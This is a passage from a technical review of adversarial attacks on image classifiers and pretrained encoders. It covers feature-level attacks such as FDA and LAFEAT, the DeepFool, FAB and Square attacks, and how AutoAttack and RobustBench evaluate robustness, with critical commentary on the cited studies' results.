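Vision transformers show a similar pattern. These networks cut an image into patches, repeatedly combine information from all of them, and collect the result in an extra vector called the class token. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) studied a 12-layer transformer using 500 pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet images. The attack made the final class token resemble that of an image from another class.

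The clean and attacked tokens stayed very similar in layers 0 to 2, drifted apart in layers 3 to 8 and separated sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the attacked token approached the target's. This experiment measured the angle between tokens, so it shows at which layers they diverged but not which class a probe could have identified from them.

Islam and colleagues then looked for units that were important on attacked images but not on clean ones, and reduced their activations. Reducing them in the first layer alone restored high accuracy, while reducing them only in the last few layers left accuracy near zero. Reducing them across the network raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 11.7% to 71.3%.

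This suggests that the attack depends on small changes in the first layer, as we would expect from the example. But a perturbation tuned to one network may fail after almost any disturbance to that network's early layers. Islam and colleagues did not report results for damping randomly chosen units, so the experiment does not show that the selected units carried the attack. They also did not describe an attack designed for the damped network, so that network's 71.3% may not reflect real robustness.

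### Can the middle layers correct the label?

If the right class remains readable in the middle layers, a classifier could take its answer from there. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, tried this on two ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks. They used clean training images to calculate the average direction of each class's activations at every block. They then measured how closely a new image's activations followed these averages through the network. If the image matched no class well, they treated it as attacked and labelled it by a vote among three middle blocks. All other images kept the network's usual label.

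| | ResNet20 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, usual output | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| Clean accuracy, with middle blocks | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy under attack, usual output | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy under attack, with middle blocks | 44.2% | 46.1% |
| Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | 52.9% | 50.7% |

Sun and colleagues found that after an attack on the output, the class is still readable in the middle blocks for nearly half of the images. They conclude that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that researchers have overlooked, but their results don't support a claim that strong. The attack, a version of PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, maximised the loss of the usual output and did not target the middle blocks. An attacker who knew about the vote could instead push the middle activations towards the average direction of a wrong class.

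The comparison with adversarial training is therefore unfair, because the attack on adversarially trained models targeted the output that the researchers scored. Sun and colleagues also used attacked images to choose the detection threshold and the three blocks, which may have raised their scores a little.

An earlier defence shows how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. *FACM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) trains what are effectively linear probes on a network's intermediate layers, then combines their predictions with the network's usual output and with modules meant to remove the perturbation from the image.

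Yang and colleagues present a proof that attacks affect the intermediate layers less than the last one. They consider the set of images that the first i probes all label correctly. Requiring another classifier, such as the network's own output, to be correct as well can only shrink this set. An adversarial image that fools the output may therefore still lie in the larger set, where all the probes are right. But this holds for classifiers in any order, so the argument does not depend on depth. It also shows only that the probes *may* be right. To conclude that they usually are, Yang and colleagues assume that the attack keeps the image as close to the original as possible.

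DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, comes close to satisfying this assumption, but PGD does not. The accuracy of the complete system on CIFAR-10 differs accordingly:

| Attack | Network alone | With FACM, attacker ignores it | With FACM, attacker targets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| DeepFool | 4.0% | 77.6% | 13.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 0.0% | 51.1% | 23.8% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.6% |

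The 11.3% under PGD does not directly measure what the probes could read, because the system also uses the network's fooled output and picks its modules partly at random. The system's network is also much shallower than the ResNet152, so its intermediate layers are closer to the output.

The last column, which is the real test of robustness, shows that most of the protection against DeepFool disappeared once the attack took the added modules into account, and almost none remained against PGD. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also combined their probes into a defence, but later attacks largely defeated it. When the attacker targeted the probe-based modules in Yang and colleagues' tests, the modules could still correct the network's labels on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

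## What happens when an attack targets features instead of the label?

Most of the attacks described so far aim for a wrong label, and they change the final-layer features only because the label depends on them. An attacker can also target the features directly, without using the label, either by making an image's features match those of a different image or by moving them as far as possible from their original values.

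### Copying another image's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took the first approach. Their attack starts from a source image x_s, such as a car, and a guide image x_g, such as a dog. It looks for the image x that solves

minimise ‖h_k(x) − h_k(x_g)‖², keeping the L-infinity norm of x − x_s below ε

where h_k(x) is the list of activations at layer k. No class appears in the formula. The main experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and a budget of 10 brightness steps out of 255.

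On 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, the network never assigned the attacked image its source's label, and it assigned the guide's label in 95% of cases. On average, 12% of the original distance between the two images' final-layer features remained after the attack. Early layers were harder to control, with 66% of the distance remaining when the attack targeted the second convolutional layer.

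An attacked image's features can be close to the guide's and still be unlike those of any natural image, so Sabour and colleagues also compared the two images' neighbours in feature space. In 71% of cases, the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class. A statistical model fitted to the guide's natural neighbours also described the attacked features well. Images from an ordinary label attack fitted much worse among their own nearest neighbours. The feature attack would therefore be hard to detect by looking for unusual final-layer features.

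The linear explanation does not account for these results. Attacking the network's linear approximation at the source image, instead of the network itself, left at least 80% of the distance to the guide. The gradient at the source image is too inaccurate for such a long move. Training does not explain the results either, because the attack worked equally well on a CaffeNet whose weights were random and orthonormal (perpendicular and of equal length).

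The attack sometimes failed on hand-drawn characters and low-resolution images. It also often failed on the final-layer features of a CaffeNet trained further to recognise photographic styles, although attacking the same network's logits was easy. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) generalises the method by allowing any list of activations as the target, whether or not an image produces it.

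### How the Feature Disruptive Attack works

Ganeshan and colleagues took the second approach. Their Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) has no guide image and works on every layer at once. It weakens the activations that were strong on the clean image and strengthens those that were weak:

1. Run the clean image through the network. At each position in layer i, calculate the mean activation across all channels. The activations above this mean form the support set S_i, which stands for the evidence behind the current prediction.
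2. For an altered image, calculate the layer's objective:

   L_i = log ‖activations outside S_i‖ − log ‖activations inside S_i‖

   where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length.
3. Add up L_i over all the layers that apply a non-linearity, and change the pixels within an L-infinity budget to raise the sum.

Suppose one position has four channels with clean activations (3, 4, 0, 1). Their mean is 2, so the support set contains the first two channels. The activations have length 5 inside the set and 1 outside it, so L_i = log(1/5) = −1.61. If the attack changes the activations to (0, 1, 3, 4), the two lengths swap and L_i rises to 1.61. The cosine distance between the clean and attacked activations is 0.69.

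Because L_i depends only on the ratio of the two lengths, a layer with large activations counts no more than a layer with small ones. The support set is a rough approximation, since a strong activation does not necessarily support the predicted class. Ganeshan and colleagues tried several cut-offs, including the median, and chose the mean across channels because it worked best.

### How much of the original remains

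The experiment compared FDA with three versions of PGD, using 1,000 images, a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The table gives the average cosine distance between the clean and attacked final-layer features.

| Attack | ResNet-152 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, away from the predicted class | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| PGD, with the Carlini–Wagner margin | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| PGD, towards the least likely class | 0.60 | 0.49 |
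| FDA | 0.81 | 0.55 |

FDA is clearly ahead on ResNet-152 but barely ahead of the best PGD version on Inception-V3. A second measure, the average shift in the features' ranks by size, is less sensitive to a few extreme values. FDA scored highest on both networks, with 19.2 against at most 16.3 for the other attacks on ResNet-152, and 19.0 against at most 17.4 on Inception-V3.

These distances do not measure lost information, and they would be easier to interpret next to the typical distance between two unrelated photographs.

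Reconstructing images from the activations gives more direct evidence. The contrast between PGD and FDA described earlier also appeared on VGG-16, where images reconstructed from the later layers after FDA showed little of the clean image. This evidence consists of example images, and a failed reconstruction may only mean that the reconstruction method could not use the remaining information about the clean image. A linear probe trained on FDA's features would be a stronger test.

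### Does the extra damage matter once the label is wrong?

For a classifier that returns one label, it adds nothing to the score. Robust accuracy treats a hound labelled "terrier" and a hound labelled "teapot" as the same error. Ganeshan and colleagues introduced two measures to separate them:

- The *new label's old rank* is the position of the new label in the network's ranking before the attack. It is high if the network has switched to a class it had considered very unlikely.
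- The *old label's new rank* is the position of the original label after the attack. It is high if the network no longer considers that label a plausible alternative.

If "terrier" was second before the attack and "hound" is second afterwards, both ranks are 2. The next table shows results for ResNet-152, which ranks 1,000 classes, with an attack budget of 4/255 and five steps. The ranks are averages over the images whose label changed.

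| Attack | Labels changed | New label's old rank | Old label's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, away from the predicted class | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| PGD, with the Carlini–Wagner margin | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| PGD, towards the least likely class | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| FDA | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

The margin attack changes the most labels but does the least other damage, because it only needs to raise the runner-up's score above that of the original class. The limited damage hardly matters for a system that only detects whether the picture shows a dog. FDA is the only one of the four attacks that scores high on both ranks.

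Even so, the output after an FDA attack contains information about the original class. On Inception-V3, that class fell to an average rank of 669. If the output contained no information about it, its average rank would be about 500, the middle of the ranking.

Ganeshan and colleagues present FDA as a stronger attack on labels too, but their results are mixed. FDA changed more labels than any version of PGD on three ordinarily trained networks and fewer than the best version on VGG-16 and ResNet-152. Its largest lead was on PNASNet, a very deep network, where it changed 99.0% of labels and PGD changed 92.6%. PGD ran for only five steps in that test, and more steps or a rescaled loss would probably have closed much of the gap. On one adversarially trained network, the margin attack changed 87.2% of labels and FDA changed 80.0%. The results for two other adversarially trained networks are identical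 on all 12 measures, so one set is probably a copying error.

### Using features to change the label

Intermediate features can also help an attack whose goal is still a wrong label. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, train a linear probe on each block of a defended network, using each channel's average over the image. The attack then runs PGD on a mixture of the network's logits and one probe's logits:

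z = β · z_out / m_out + (1 − β) · z_mid / m_mid

Here m_out and m_mid are the margins of the network and the probe. Dividing by them prevents saturation, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the network and the probe. Each step raises the cross-entropy loss of z. While the probe is wrong, β is 1, so the attack concentrates on the output. The attack stops when the network's label is wrong.

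Targeting features can help when a defence has made the output loss nearly flat or misleading, because a probe on those features gives the attacker a second gradient. The most vulnerable block was usually the last one before the output, although in one defence it was the sixth from the end.

Yu, Gao and Xu tested their attack, LAFEAT, on 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. It reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack on all of them, with fewer passes through the network in the worst case. The difference was at most 0.16 percentage points on 12 defences and between 0.22 and 2.26 points on the other eight. Ordinary PGD had greatly overestimated the robustness of several of those eight. One had 78.68% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, 13.42% under AutoAttack and 11.16% under LAFEAT. Using the features therefore made the attack slightly stronger, but AutoAttack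 had already exposed most of the weakness without them.

Besides attacking features, LAFEAT rescales the loss, shrinks its steps and uses multiple targets. To isolate the effect of the features, the researchers tested all 16 combinations of these four techniques on 14 defences. The other three together beat AutoAttack on nine defences, and adding the features raised this to all 14.

### Tasks that use features without a class label

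Feature damage matters most when another system uses the features. Ganeshan and colleagues tested this on Show and Tell, a captioning system whose developers had started from an Inception-V3 classifier and trained it for two million more steps. The attacks used only the original classifier, with a budget of 8/255. CIDEr measures how closely a caption agrees with human-written ones, and SPICE compares the objects and relations they mention.

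| Input | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 103.2 | 18.1 |
| PGD, away from the predicted class | 48.0 | 9.6 |
| FDA | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| White noise instead of an image | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The captions kept about half their score after PGD, but after FDA they were hardly better than captions for white noise. When the attacker had the captioning system's weights, FDA lowered CIDEr to 4.1, compared with 10.8 for an attack designed for captioning. These scores are better evidence of lost information than the reconstructed images, because they show that a working system could no longer use the features.

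Style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, gave a similar result. One method, which takes the photograph's content from a classifier's intermediate features, worked as well on PGD images as on clean ones but failed on FDA images. A faster method uses a single network that produces no class scores, so a label attack has no loss to maximise, but FDA works unchanged. The evidence is again a set of example pictures.

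In *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) maximise a simpler objective, the distance between the clean and altered images' activations at one middle layer of VGG-16, which requires no labels or support set. The attack starts from random noise because the distance is zero at the clean image and there is no gradient to follow.

Images altered this way also disrupted networks built for other tasks, even though the attack did not use those networks' weights. The average precision of RetinaNet, an object detector, fell from 53.8% to 22.8% with a budget of 8/255 and to 5.2% with a budget of 16/255. The share of pixels labeled correctly by SegNet, which labels every pixel of a street scene, fell from 79.7% to 52.5% at 8/255 and to 32.6% at 16/255.

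The feature attack depended on VGG networks, because Inception and ResNet features did not distort enough within the budget. When the attacker had the weights of a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the feature attack reduced its accuracy to 11.9%, while the basic iterative method reduced it to 2.5%. Images made on that classifier had almost no effect on the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, whether they came from the feature attack or the label attacks. An attacker who knows the classifier and only wants a wrong label is therefore better off attacking the label.

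### One encoder, many classifiers

Many developers add a small classifier of their own to a downloaded encoder, which is a network that someone else has trained, usually on unlabelled images. The encoder's output takes the place of the final-layer features. *Dithering Defense* (2026) uses a single encoder, DINOv2, for classification, segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval. An attacker can download the same encoder and damage its output without knowing what anyone has built on it.

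*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of one such attack, AdvEncoder, which adds the same perturbation, of at most 10/255, to every image. The table shows average results over 11 encoders, each trained on CIFAR-10 images by a different method. Each task has a separate classifier.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
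|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 22.4% |
| Animals (ANIMALS10) | 88.5% | 54.2% |
| Everyday objects (STL10) | 82.6% | 52.0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 79.2% | 17.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66.4% | 13.1% |

AdvEncoder only tries to change the label. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) return to using a guide image, which they call a threat image, to choose the outcome. They train a generator network to produce a separate perturbation for each picture that moves the encoder's output to that of the threat image. Any classifier built on the encoder should then give the picture the same label as the threat image, even though the attacker does not know the classes.

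With a generator trained on ANIMALS10 images, this attack succeeded on an average of 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images, 95.4% of STL10 images and 97.7% of ANIMALS10 images. The training images matter, since a generator trained on CIFAR-10 succeeded on only 60.8% of ANIMALS10 images. Tailoring the change to each image matters even more. In a test on ANIMALS10 where the generator succeeded almost 100% of the time, a single perturbation shared by all images succeeded 9.1% of the time.

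The attack still worked when users further trained the encoder on STL10 along with their own classifier, with an average success rate above 99% for five encoders and 84% for a sixth. Lei and colleagues attribute this to how little such training changes an encoder that has already learned good features. The attack also worked on CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, and on image retrieval, where the system returned pictures of the threat image's class.

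Some encoders are harder to attack than others. *Backbone is All You Need*, a 2026 study of detectors for AI-generated images, reports that attacks through the encoder never exceeded a success rate of 0.62 against DINOv2. It attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's features, which the encoder learned by comparing whole images and patches.

Adversarial training of the encoder is an obvious defence, but it can reduce accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. In one test that Lei, Yang and Zhang cite, a method called Gen-AF raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Adversarial training may also be impractical for an encoder inside a larger system. PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, relies on a frozen encoder, and *Dithering Defense* notes that adversarial training would require retraining the whole model.

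Lei, Yang and Zhang propose ZePAD, which they say adds robustness without lowering clean accuracy. It combines two adversarially trained public encoders with a third trained only on the user's clean data, and gives more weight to whichever is most confident. On images of house numbers, average clean accuracy rose from 66.4% to 94.6% and accuracy under attack from 13.1% to 87.0%. Much of the gain in clean accuracy probably comes from the third encoder, since the undefended system had no encoder trained on house numbers.

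Part of the robustness also seems to come from adding encoders that the attack did not target. In one test on ANIMALS10, accuracy under attack was 35.5% for the original encoder, 59.4% for the three-encoder system without adversarial training and 74.7% for the full system. Lei, Yang and Zhang also report that ZePAD kept 80.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a "white-box" test, where the attacker knows both public encoders. But that attacker lacks the third encoder and the classifiers, so the test does not show how accurate ZePAD would be under an attack that computes gradients through the whole system.

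## Which attacks make up the standard robustness test?

To compare two defences fairly, researchers need to test both with the same attacks and settings. Most now use AutoAttack. Its four attacks work on different principles, because a defence that blocks one kind may fail against another.

### Four families of attack

The standard attacks differ in what they search for and in how much access to the model they need.

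| Family | What the attack searches for | Access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-budget gradient attacks | The highest loss within a budget | Weights | FGSM, PGD, APGD |
| Minimum-norm attacks | The smallest change that causes a misclassification | Weights | DeepFool, FAB, Carlini–Wagner |
| Sparse attacks | A change to very few pixels | Usually weights | JSMA, Carlini–Wagner (L0 version) |
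| Black-box search | A misclassification, found by trial and error | Scores or labels | Square Attack |

The families overlap. For example, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack is both a minimum-norm attack and a sparse one. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) describes JSMA as guided by saliency, meaning it first changes the pixels with the most influence on the output.

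AutoAttack includes no sparse attacks, which make large changes to a few pixels, so a good score does not show how robust a model is to them. Croce and colleagues list sparse attacks as a possible addition to RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes several kinds of black-box attack. Score-based attacks use the network's score for every class, while decision-based attacks use only the label it predicts. Transfer attacks find adversarial examples on a similar model that the attacker controls, then try them on the target.

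### DeepFool: a step to the nearest boundary

Suppose a classifier has two classes and gives each image x a score f(x), which is positive for one class and negative for the other. If f were linear with weights w, the shortest L2 change that reaches the boundary would be

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

Because a neural network is not linear, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the gradient at the current image as w, takes the step, and repeats with a new gradient until the label changes.

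For example, if an image has two pixel values, (0.8, 0.6), a score of 1 and a gradient w of (3, 4), then ‖w‖² is 25 and the first step r is (−0.12, −0.16). This step has length 0.2 and leads to (0.68, 0.44), where the score would be zero if the network were linear. If the score there is instead 0.1 and the gradient is (2, 1), the next step is (−0.04, −0.02) and leads to (0.64, 0.42), which is 0.241 from the original image. Such steps can end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02 to cross it.

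With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary of each wrong class k and steps towards the nearest:

distance to class k = |z_k − z_y| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖

The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. If "cat" is 2 logits behind "dog" and the gradient of the difference has length 10, the cat boundary is about 0.2 away. If "car" is 3 logits behind "dog" but the gradient of that difference has length 30, the car boundary is closer, at about 0.1.

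On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 12% for FGSM and 2.4% for the original method by Szegedy and colleagues. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, and the original method took more than 50. The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

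DeepFool is greedy, so it does not guarantee the smallest change that fools the classifier. Each step takes the shortest route from the current image to the estimated decision boundary, without minimizing the total distance from the original image.

### FAB: staying close to the original

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, added a pull toward the original image. At each step, their attack, FAB, uses the same straight-line approximation of the boundary as DeepFool. It then finds the point on that line nearest the current image and the point nearest the original image, and moves to a weighted average of the two.

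In the example, the first step is the same as DeepFool's because the current image is still the original. At the second step, the approximate boundary is the line on which twice the first pixel value plus the second equals 1.70. The point on this line nearest to the current image is (0.64, 0.42), where DeepFool would go, and the point nearest to the original is (0.60, 0.50). On CIFAR-10, FAB gives the second point a weight of at most 10%. With a weight of 10%, FAB moves to (0.636, 0.428), ignoring a small overshoot. This point is 0.238 from the original, compared with 0.241 for DeepFool's, which is a small gain, but FAB takes many steps.

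FAB also differs from DeepFool in three other ways:

- It finds the nearest boundary point among valid images, whereas DeepFool ignores the limits on pixel values and clips the result afterwards.
- When it finds a misclassified image, it moves 10% of the way back to the original and continues, while DeepFool stops.
- It finishes with a short search along the line between the original and the best adversarial example, and it can restart from random points.

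FAB searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel each image, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each.

FAB also avoids the saturation problem that makes cross-entropy attacks fail. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the score and its gradient by 100, and these factors cancel in the formula for r. On the network by Pang and colleagues on which cross-entropy gave a misleading result, Croce and Hein had to rescale the logits and use larger steps to lower the accuracy under PGD from 90.2% to 2.5%. FAB lowered it to 0.3% without either change.

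Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each. Under the L2 norm, average robust accuracy was 56.1% with DeepFool, 44.9% with PGD and 35.6% with FAB. Under the L-infinity norm, it was only 0.6 points lower with FAB than with PGD. On a restricted version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB under both norms.

### Square Attack: search without gradients

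Square Attack needs only the network's scores. Its L-infinity version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and changes each colour in each stripe by either +ε or −ε. It then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and change the original values throughout the square by that amount.
3. Run the network on the result. Keep the new square if the margin is lower than before, and otherwise discard it.

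If the margin is 1.2 and a new square lowers it to 1.1, the attack keeps the square. If the next one raises it to 1.3, the attack removes that square and tries another. The search ends when the margin becomes negative or the attack runs out of queries.

The squares shrink over time, much as step sizes do in a gradient attack. With AutoAttack's settings, the squares on a CIFAR-10 image start 29 pixels wide, nearly filling it, and are four pixels wide by the end of a 5,000-query run. Throughout the run, nearly every pixel value is changed by the full amount the budget allows. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful L-infinity attacks usually end up at this limit. They chose squares because convolutional filters process neighbouring pixels together. In their ImageNet tests, the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind.

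On most networks, an attack that ignores the gradient is weaker than one that uses it, but the test includes one because some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. One such defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the pixels can alter which activations survive, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide to the output for nearby images. A network with this defence had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. FAB did not reduce this accuracy, and the better of two APGD attacks reduced it to 32.34%. Square Attack, which ignores the gradient, reduced it to 20.44%.

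### Four attacks in sequence

Croce and Hein combined FAB and Square Attack with two versions of APGD to form AutoAttack. It runs them in a fixed order and with fixed settings:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, for up to 5,000 queries.

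The standard test uses the targeted version of FAB because the untargeted version computes the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much computation with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The targeted version computes only the gradient of the difference between two logits.

Each attack runs only on the images that have survived so far, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Suppose a tester runs AutoAttack on 100 images:

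| Stage | Images tested | Newly misclassified | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 12 | 88 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 88 | 34 | 54 |
| APGD, targeted | 54 | 4 | 50 |
| FAB, targeted | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Square Attack | 49 | 0 | 49 |

The robust accuracy is 49%. If the tester had run each of the four attacks separately on all the images, they might have left accuracies of 54%, 51%, 52% and 58%. Both the average, about 54%, and the lowest score, 51%, would overstate the model's robustness, because a real attacker needs only one method that works on each image.

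Apart from random variation, the order of the attacks does not affect the final score, but starting with a fast and effective attack saves computation because it leaves fewer images for the slower ones.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that always give the same output for the same image. The robust accuracy it measured was lower than the published figure for every model except one, where it was 0.03 points higher. That model came from Qin and colleagues, who had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

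The score fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the 49 models, and by more than 30 for eight of those 13. For most of the others, it fell by less than six. Some of the original papers reported results on only part of the test set, which might explain a small difference but not one of 30 points.

The new scores also changed the ranking. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. A network by Zhang and Xu fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, and one by Wang and Zhang fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, so both ended up below it. Researchers who trusted the published scores would have pursued ideas that were worse than the method they were trying to improve. An MNIST defence with a published score of 64.25% fell to 0%.

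No attack in AutoAttack was reliable alone. For each attack, the next table shows how many of the 49 published scores it would have lowered by itself. It also shows the largest gap, on any one model, between robust accuracy under that attack and robust accuracy under the AutoAttack member that worked best on that model.

| Member | Published scores lowered | Largest gap to the best member |
|---|---|---|
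| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted | 45 | 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 89 points |

Croce and Hein report that Square Attack's largest gap is 70 points, but on one network in their appendix it left 88.55% accuracy while targeted APGD left 0.01%. On all nine MNIST networks, however, Square Attack was the strongest member or tied for strongest.

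Combining the attacks also helped when their individual scores were close. On Wang and Zhang's network, robust accuracy was 29.73% under targeted APGD alone and 29.10% under FAB alone, but 26.93% under all four attacks together.

AutoAttack can still change the conclusions of a study. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added several defensive modules to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network:

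| Network | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Without a module | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| With CAS, a module from 2021 | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| With A3, their own module | 58.66% | 47.28% |

CAS appears to help slightly when the network is tested with PGD, but to do slight harm when it is tested with AutoAttack. A3 improves the network in both tests, by 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack.

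Some researchers don't use the standard test. Khan and colleagues cite the 2020 results as evidence that published defences are often less robust than reported, but they tested their own defence only with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### Models that answer at random

Some defences add randomness, for example by altering the image in a different way each time. The gradient then changes from one pass to the next, and an image that fools the model once may not fool it again. Croce and Hein therefore made a second version of AutoAttack with four changes:

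- APGD averages the gradient over 20 passes before each step, a technique called expectation over transformation.
- APGD uses only untargeted losses.
- Square Attack keeps a square only if it lowers the margin on average over 20 passes, and runs for 1,000 iterations.
- FAB is absent, because it stops so close to the boundary that a little randomness would undo its work.

Croce and Hein then classified each attacked image five times and averaged the results. They tested nine combinations of randomised model and budget, and each had a lower robust accuracy than its developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in seven cases and more than 25 in three. One model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.8%, but Croce and Hein measured 26.3%.

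Cross-entropy was the best loss here, although it failed badly on some of the other models. It keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the predicted label has changed, so the wrong label is more likely to remain after the next random alteration.

### RobustBench's rules and AutoAttack's warnings

RobustBench does not accept every kind of model. Croce and colleagues set three conditions, each of which excludes a design that can make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust:

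- The model's gradients must not generally be zero. A model that first rounds pixel values to a few levels breaks this rule, because a small change to a pixel usually has no effect until it crosses a rounding threshold.
- The model must give the same output each time it sees the same image. Averaging over random passes often helps an attacker, but not always enough to give a reliable score.
- The model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Some defences search for a cleaned-up version of the image first, and computing gradients through such a search is difficult or very expensive.

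The RobustBench leaderboard requires a public paper describing each defence. The defence's developers must also share the trained weights with the RobustBench team, who run AutoAttack themselves. The team may temporarily list a model without its weights, but marks the result as unverified. If another attack gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows that figure too.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions could discourage research on the excluded designs. They chose reliable scores over openness and say they will relax the rules if someone develops a dependable standard test for such models. An excluded defence may still work, but testing it requires attacks made for that defence.

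AutoAttack also prints a warning when a model seems to break one of these rules, or when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three gradient-based attacks have finished. That is more than 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An attack with full access to the model should normally do at least as well as one that uses only its output scores. If it does worse, the model's gradients are probably misleading.

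The warning was useful for the k-winners-take-all network, where it correctly indicated that AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy was still too high. That estimate was 18.50%, well below the 52.4% that the network's developers had reported, but Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the reduction. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

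### What the test costs

AutoAttack is slowest on the most robust models because every image that survives goes through all four attacks. Croce and colleagues timed it on one Tesla V100, a 2017 graphics processor. It took 11.8 hours for a CIFAR-10 model with 62.82% robust accuracy under the L-infinity norm, and 15.1 hours for one with 78.80% under the L2 norm. Repeating the test with different random numbers hardly changed the scores, which had standard deviations below 0.02 points.

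Later models are larger as well as more robust. Pan, Wu and colleagues estimate in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* that testing the top two CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at the time would take 114.6 and 177.0 hours on the same processor. Comparing ten versions of a defence of that size would take more than a month.

### Can parts of the test be dropped?

In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured how much each attack in AutoAttack contributes. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against three adversarially trained networks and the k-winners-take-all network. The table shows the success rate at L-infinity 8/255 as they added each attack, and the total time for the first network.

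| Attacks | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | k-winners-take-all | Time, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% | 74 s |
| + APGD, targeted | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% | 556 s |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% | 1,258 s |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 2,449 s |

FAB and Square Attack together found at most one more adversarial example in 1,000 images on the three adversarially trained networks. On the WideResNet, they took 77% of the running time and found no additional examples. Random starting points and averaged gradients made almost no difference to the results on these networks. Square Attack was essential only on the k-winners-take-all network, where it added 10.9 points.

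Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and saving the full set for models with suspect gradients. This is sensible for a new version of a well-understood defence. With an unfamiliar defence, the tester may not know whether the gradients are suspect, and the shorter test omits Square Attack, which triggers the warning about them.

Running Square Attack on only a sample of the surviving images would be a precaution that takes less computation. It fooled the k-winners-take-all network on about 109 of the 244 images that had survived the other attacks, so a sample of just 50 would have been enough to reveal the problem. A small sample could still miss a defence that makes gradients misleading on only a few images.

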